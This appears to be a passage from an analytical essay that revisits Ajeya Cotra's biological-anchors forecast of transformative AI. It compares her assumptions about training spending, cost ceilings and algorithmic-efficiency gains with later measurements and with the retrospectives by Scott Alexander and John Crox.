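Two models from Elon Musk's company xAI offer a check on Cotra's spending level for 2025. Berg and Ho put Grok 3, from early 2025, at around 4e26 FLOP, which is what Cotra expected $1 billion to buy that year. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, from later in 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP and in 2026 still listed it as the largest known run. Renting H100s at $2 an hour for that much computation would cost about $700 million. Using Epoch AI's database, Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive run as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, which suggests about $400 million.

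Adjusted for inflation, Cotra's $1 billion was therefore two to three times too high. Her original figure for FLOP per dollar was too low by about the same factor, so the errors cancelled and her projection of the largest run's compute was almost exactly right. The superforecasters' $35 million was too low by a factor of ten or more.

No comparable estimate exists for a named run of 2026, and AI companies rarely publish such figures, so the growth rate since 2025 is harder to judge than the level of spending. A tenfold rise between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and July 2026 means growth of about 2 times a year, well below Epoch AI's 3.5. But Cotra's two-year doubling time means growth of 1.4 times a year, so even the slower estimate suggests that her projection slows spending growth too early.

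Companies' total spending on compute has risen much faster than the cost of their largest runs. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending also covers experiments, smaller models and inference (the computation that answers users' requests). In 2025, by Epoch AI's breakdown, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference.

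Those figures raise a doubt about Cotra's assumption that a project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final run. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's largest models of 2025, is 1.5e26 FLOP, or about $200 million at H100 rental prices. Anthropic's research compute that year cost about 20 times as much. That compute went towards several models, so the ratio for any one of them is lower. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using large amounts of compute for experiments to find the best training recipe before committing to an expensive run. If that continues, the cost of the largest run may grow more slowly than companies' total spending on compute.

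Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' expected AI capital spending in 2026 at nearly $700 billion. This is about 2.3% of American GDP, almost three times Apollo's peak share, although some of the money pays for data centres that will open later. Many companies and customers share the resulting capacity, so the total is a poor guide to what one project would spend on one run. It does show that private investors will put more than 1% of GDP into AI hardware in a year, without the government programme that Cotra's comparison with Apollo might suggest is needed.

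### Whether the growth can continue

Spending that grows 2.4 times a year from $1 billion would exceed the size of the American economy within about thirteen years, so the growth must eventually slow. Cash is one possible limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth in spending would then depend on lenders and investors. Epoch AI also notes that AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that producing computing capacity much faster would require dramatic economic changes.

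Another limit is the length of a run. Longer training has supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer can instead start later with better chips and algorithms. Developers would reach that length around 2027. After that, they would need to add chips faster to maintain the same growth.

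Electricity seems less likely to stop the growth this decade. Epoch AI calculates that data-centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts, which companies have discussed building by 2030, could support runs of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. Cotra's budget for 2030 would buy only 9e27 FLOP. Even if budgets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, the largest would buy about 1.3e29 FLOP, still within that range. Berg and Ho argue that a national project could go faster. If the US government pooled private chips and invested the same share of GDP as the Apollo program did at its peak, it could complete a run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity planned for that year. Berg and Ho assume ample political support and concede that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

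Revenue is the main reason to think budgets can keep rising for now. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and that Anthropic's reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's plans for new data centres and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

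Companies could also spend much more on one run without increasing their total spending. Half of Anthropic's compute spending for one quarter would pay for a $5 billion run, close to the $5.7 billion that Cotra projected for 2030. The hardware for such a run is nearly in place. The largest data centre that Epoch AI tracks, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Running all of it for 100 days at 40% utilisation would give about 2.4e27 FLOP, five times the compute used to train Grok 4.

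In an older forecast from Epoch AI, Ben Cottier estimated when the most expensive training run would pass $233 billion, about 1% of American GDP in 2021. It would do so in 2032 if the historical trend held, but he expected growth to slow and gave 2040 as his best guess, with a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062. His slower path starts from $380 million in 2025, close to what the evidence now suggests, and grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, which is still faster than Cotra expected.

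### How far the date moves

Faster spending has surprisingly little effect on the medium-horizon example. The rows below change only the spending inputs:

| Spending path from 2025 | Budget reaches ceiling | Affordable in about |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, doubling every 2 years (original) | 2042 | 2044 |
| $1 billion, growing 2.4 times a year | 2031 or 2032 | 2044 |
| $1 billion, growing 3.5 times a year | 2029 or 2030 | 2044 |
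| 2.4 times a year, ceiling of 2% of GDP | 2032 | 2043 |
| 2.4 times a year, ceiling of 0.1% of GDP | 2028 or 2029 | 2051 |
| $35 million, doubling every 8.4 years | Not this century | 2065 |

If the budget grows 2.4-fold each year, it reaches the ceiling about eleven years sooner than in Cotra's baseline. It is then close to $300 billion, but the training run it can buy is still about 4,400 times too small. Improvements in hardware and algorithms take until 2044 to close that gap. By then the baseline budget has also reached the ceiling, so the two budgets are equal.

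Faster spending brings the date forward more for models with lower compute requirements, because they become affordable while the two spending paths still differ. If the requirement is a hundred times smaller, the date moves from about 2039 to 2037. With the same algorithmic progress, the largest shift is about three and a half years, for a requirement near 7e30 FLOP. Cotra's underestimate of spending growth therefore matters most to people who think transformative AI needs much less compute than her median.

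The ceiling is more questionable than the speed of reaching it. Cotra's budget pays for the use of chips during a run, and buying those chips costs far more. An H100 costs about $4,800 to rent for 100 days at $2 an hour, but about $30,000 to buy. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues put the purchase price of the hardware at $800 million, twenty times the cost of the run. If chips cost 6 to 20 times as much as the run, a $430 billion run in 2044 would use chips worth $2.7 trillion to $8.6 trillion, or 6% to 20% of that year's American GDP. The whole Apollo programme cost a total of 3.6% of GDP over its peak years. If a project could pay at most 1% of GDP for the chips, the budget for the run would stop near 0.1% of GDP and the date would move to about 2051. Cotra's higher ceiling remains possible if the industry has built that much hardware for other purposes by then, but one project would have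 to rent a large part of it for months.

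## Algorithmic progress: how fast the requirement falls

Cotra wrote that algorithmic progress was the part of her four-part model she had "spent the least time thinking about", and it is also the part that later measurements contradict most.

Cotra's main evidence was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six leading image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the 2012 performance of AlexNet, the oldest of them. By 2019 this took 44 times less computation than AlexNet had needed. On a curve fitted to the six results, the requirement halves about every 16 months. She also cited software for solving optimisation problems, whose running time on fixed hardware halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. An older survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

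Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model than for image classification, and Astral Codex Ten quotes her reasons. Researchers can directly reduce the computation needed for image classification, but nobody has trained a transformative model, so nobody can measure and reduce the computation that training one takes. Reductions have to carry over from work on other tasks. A transformative model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement before the total computation halved. Cotra saw "massive room for judgment" in how much to adjust for these differences, and expected some readers to adjust in the opposite direction.

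She chose these values for the six anchors:

| Anchor | Halving time | Maximum gain | Maximum reached at Cotra's rate | Maximum reached at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 2043 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100-fold | 2040 | 2024 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 2050 | 2026 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 2040 | 2026 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 2047 | 2028 |
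| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 2053 | 2030 |

The last two columns count from 2020 and assume that progress stops at each maximum. The final column uses the threefold yearly gain that Epoch AI has estimated from its work on image and language models. At that rate, four of the six anchors would already have reached the maximum progress Cotra allowed.

### Later measurements

The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They collected more than 200 published results on two standard bodies of text, covering 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law, which relates performance to model size and the amount of training data, and credited algorithms with the improvement that scale did not explain. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every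 8 months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, and its slow end is close to the two years that Cotra assumed for the medium-horizon anchor.

Other approaches give similar central figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, compares Epoch AI's estimate with two others. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year, and a study of the falling price of using openly available models put it at about threefold after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for a gain of tenfold a year or more, and counts better training data as part of it.

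All of these figures assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training small language models with and without particular innovations. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold total gain that Epoch AI's estimate implies between 2012 and 2023. Most individual changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but the measured improvement from combining the changes was 7.9-fold.

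The gap narrows at larger scales. The transformer, the network design that language models have used since 2017, needed about 8 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When the results are extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues reviewed give a combined gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributes a factor of 3.7. These estimates extend far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters.

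This breakdown matters for Cotra because her requirement already assumes the algorithms of 2020, including the transformer. If the transformer accounts for a factor of 352 out of the total of 3,360, later advances account for at most a factor of 9.5. A factor of 9.5 over the six years from 2017 to 2023 is a halving time of about 22 months, close to her two years. But the total leaves out improvements in training data and in how models split text into units, because Gundlach and colleagues thought the available estimates were too uncertain. It also leaves out training after the first stage.

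Data is a large omission. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better designs raised it 3.7-fold. The gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold in six years, which means the compute requirement halved every 13 months. These runs used at most 1e19 FLOP, about one 50-millionth of the compute used for Grok 4. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps large models less, and that new designs mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible.

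| Evidence | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's medium-horizon assumption | 1.4-fold | 24 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, after the transformer, without data | at most 1.5-fold | 22 months |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Patel and Han, small language models, with data | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8-fold | 8 months |

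None of this evidence concerns a transformative task. Predicting text is a better proxy than classifying images because language models now do many kinds of work, but it still leaves out a lot, as recent data from OpenAI illustrate. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, who now works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, helped to analyse these figures there. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster.

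A forum commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that the sharp change came after OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research and spare compute at once. The change therefore need not mean that researchers began finding better algorithms faster. More compute and better algorithms both reduce the loss, so the curve alone does not give a halving time.

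Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss also leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Estimates from text prediction alone therefore probably understate recent progress on the kinds of work that would make a model transformative.

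### What the retrospectives blame

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model, in which AI systems speed up research as they become able to do more of it. John Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's measurements. He estimated that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in Davidson's original settings. Scott Alexander drew on Crox's work for his 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, and concluded that Cotra's forecast had gone wrong mainly on algorithms. Alexander gives the measured growth as 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the older forecasts.

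The figure of 3.6 overstates Cotra's forecast. Her hardware trend multiplies compute by 1.32 a year, her spending trend by 1.41 and her algorithmic trends by 1.22 to 1.41, for a total of 2.3 to 2.6. The gap between her forecast and the measurements is therefore larger than Alexander's comparison suggests.

He is right that the main cause was underestimating algorithmic progress, at least up to 2025. Cotra's projection of the physical compute in that year's largest run was almost exactly right, so her error in effective compute came from algorithms. Her medium-horizon rate gives a 5.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2020 and 2025, while a threefold gain each year gives 243-fold. After 2025, the slow growth in spending that she projected adds to the error.

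Cotra assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured, but in logarithmic terms this explains only a quarter to a third of the gap between her rate and a threefold gain each year. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time means 0.75 halvings a year. Cotra reduced this to 0.5 for a two-year halving time or 0.33 for a three-year one. A threefold gain means 1.58 halvings a year, so most of the gap was already present in Hernandez and Brown's figure.

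Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. He says later research found that measured rates differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple savings, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. His explanation is plausible, though the small-scale results for language models suggest that the size of the training run also matters.

### The rate and the ceiling

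Alexander also claims that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current views, which centre on dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. In the medium-horizon example, this is true only if the correction also removes the limit on total progress. The dates below count algorithmic gains from 2020, since some of the faster progress took place before 2025:

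| Algorithmic gain per year | 1,000-fold ceiling | 10,000-fold ceiling | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41-fold (Cotra) | 2044 | 2042 | 2042 |
| 1.68-fold (Hernandez and Brown) | 2044 | 2039 | 2039 |
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 2044 | 2039 | 2037 |
| Threefold | 2044 | 2039 | 2032 |
| Threefold, with spending growing 2.4 times a year | 2044 | 2036 | 2031 |

With Cotra's ceiling, even threefold gains barely change the date. The requirement falls to 3e31 FLOP by 2026 and stays there, and the compute that hardware and budgets allow doesn't reach that level until about 2044. Without the ceiling, the requirement keeps falling and the date moves to about 2032, or to about 2035 or 2036 if the count starts in 2025, as in the original example.

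Reaching the 2032 date takes a total algorithmic gain of roughly 740,000-fold, which would bring the requirement down to about 4e28 FLOP, only four times the lifetime anchor. If that anchor is roughly right, human learning shows that such efficiency is possible, but not that researchers can reach it within twelve years. But a thousandfold limit is hard to defend if the threefold rate is real, because progress would have had to stop this year.

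Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox's result depends on more than faster growth. Crox also judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and on that basis he cut the training requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP. Faster growth alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

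### Research effort and automated research

Cotra assumes that algorithmic trends continue at the same rate regardless of research investment. In 2022 she called this a weakness, because research funding could grow faster than before and AI systems that were not yet transformative could do some of the research.

In Davidson's model, algorithmic progress can speed up or slow down because it depends on research inputs, meaning researchers and the computation for their experiments. Each doubling of these inputs produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. To reproduce a threefold yearly gain, Crox had to let inputs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year. If they grew by only 20% a year, efficiency would improve by about 26% a year, slower than Cotra's medium-horizon rate. Companies can't sustain 2.4-fold yearly growth in research indefinitely, so a threefold trend will last only if AI systems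 take over much of the work.

AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. Alexander wrote in early 2026 that AI's contribution to its own improvement had barely started to have effects. By July, according to METR's *Notes*, Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what individual researchers at Anthropic could achieve.

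One reply to Cotra in 2022 was that compute for experiments, rather than human labour, limits AI research. If so, automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that if new algorithms help only in larger training runs, a sudden improvement in algorithms can't produce unlimited gains until developers have accumulated the compute to use it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes the related point that the gain from better algorithms at a fixed budget may depend on the size of that budget.

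In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small. He reasons that AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so little of the measured gain would come from larger runs. This depends on his guess about what companies do, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

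The feedback may affect the date itself less than the years that follow. In Crox's central scenario, it brings full automation forward by just one or two years, because research accelerates sharply only after AI systems can do more than 80% of it.

### New paradigms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, rejected the idea that algorithms improve along a smooth trend. As Astral Codex Ten summarises his argument, a new paradigm could make the old calculations irrelevant, much as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could in 1920. If deep learning were going to succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would have decades to look for a better method and would probably find one before then.

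Cotra distinguished steady improvement from breakthroughs that make an impossible training run feasible, but her halving times describe only steady improvement. Alexander replies that no such breakthrough has occurred since 2020 and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends. He says that models that reason at length before answering, which arrived around 2024, were a real break, but too small to be the paradigm shift Yudkowsky had in mind.

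That reply is fair for the period so far, though progress has been less smooth than a halving time implies. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the transformer alone accounts for most of the progress between 2012 and 2023, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating a trend. Compute still mattered, because the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run.
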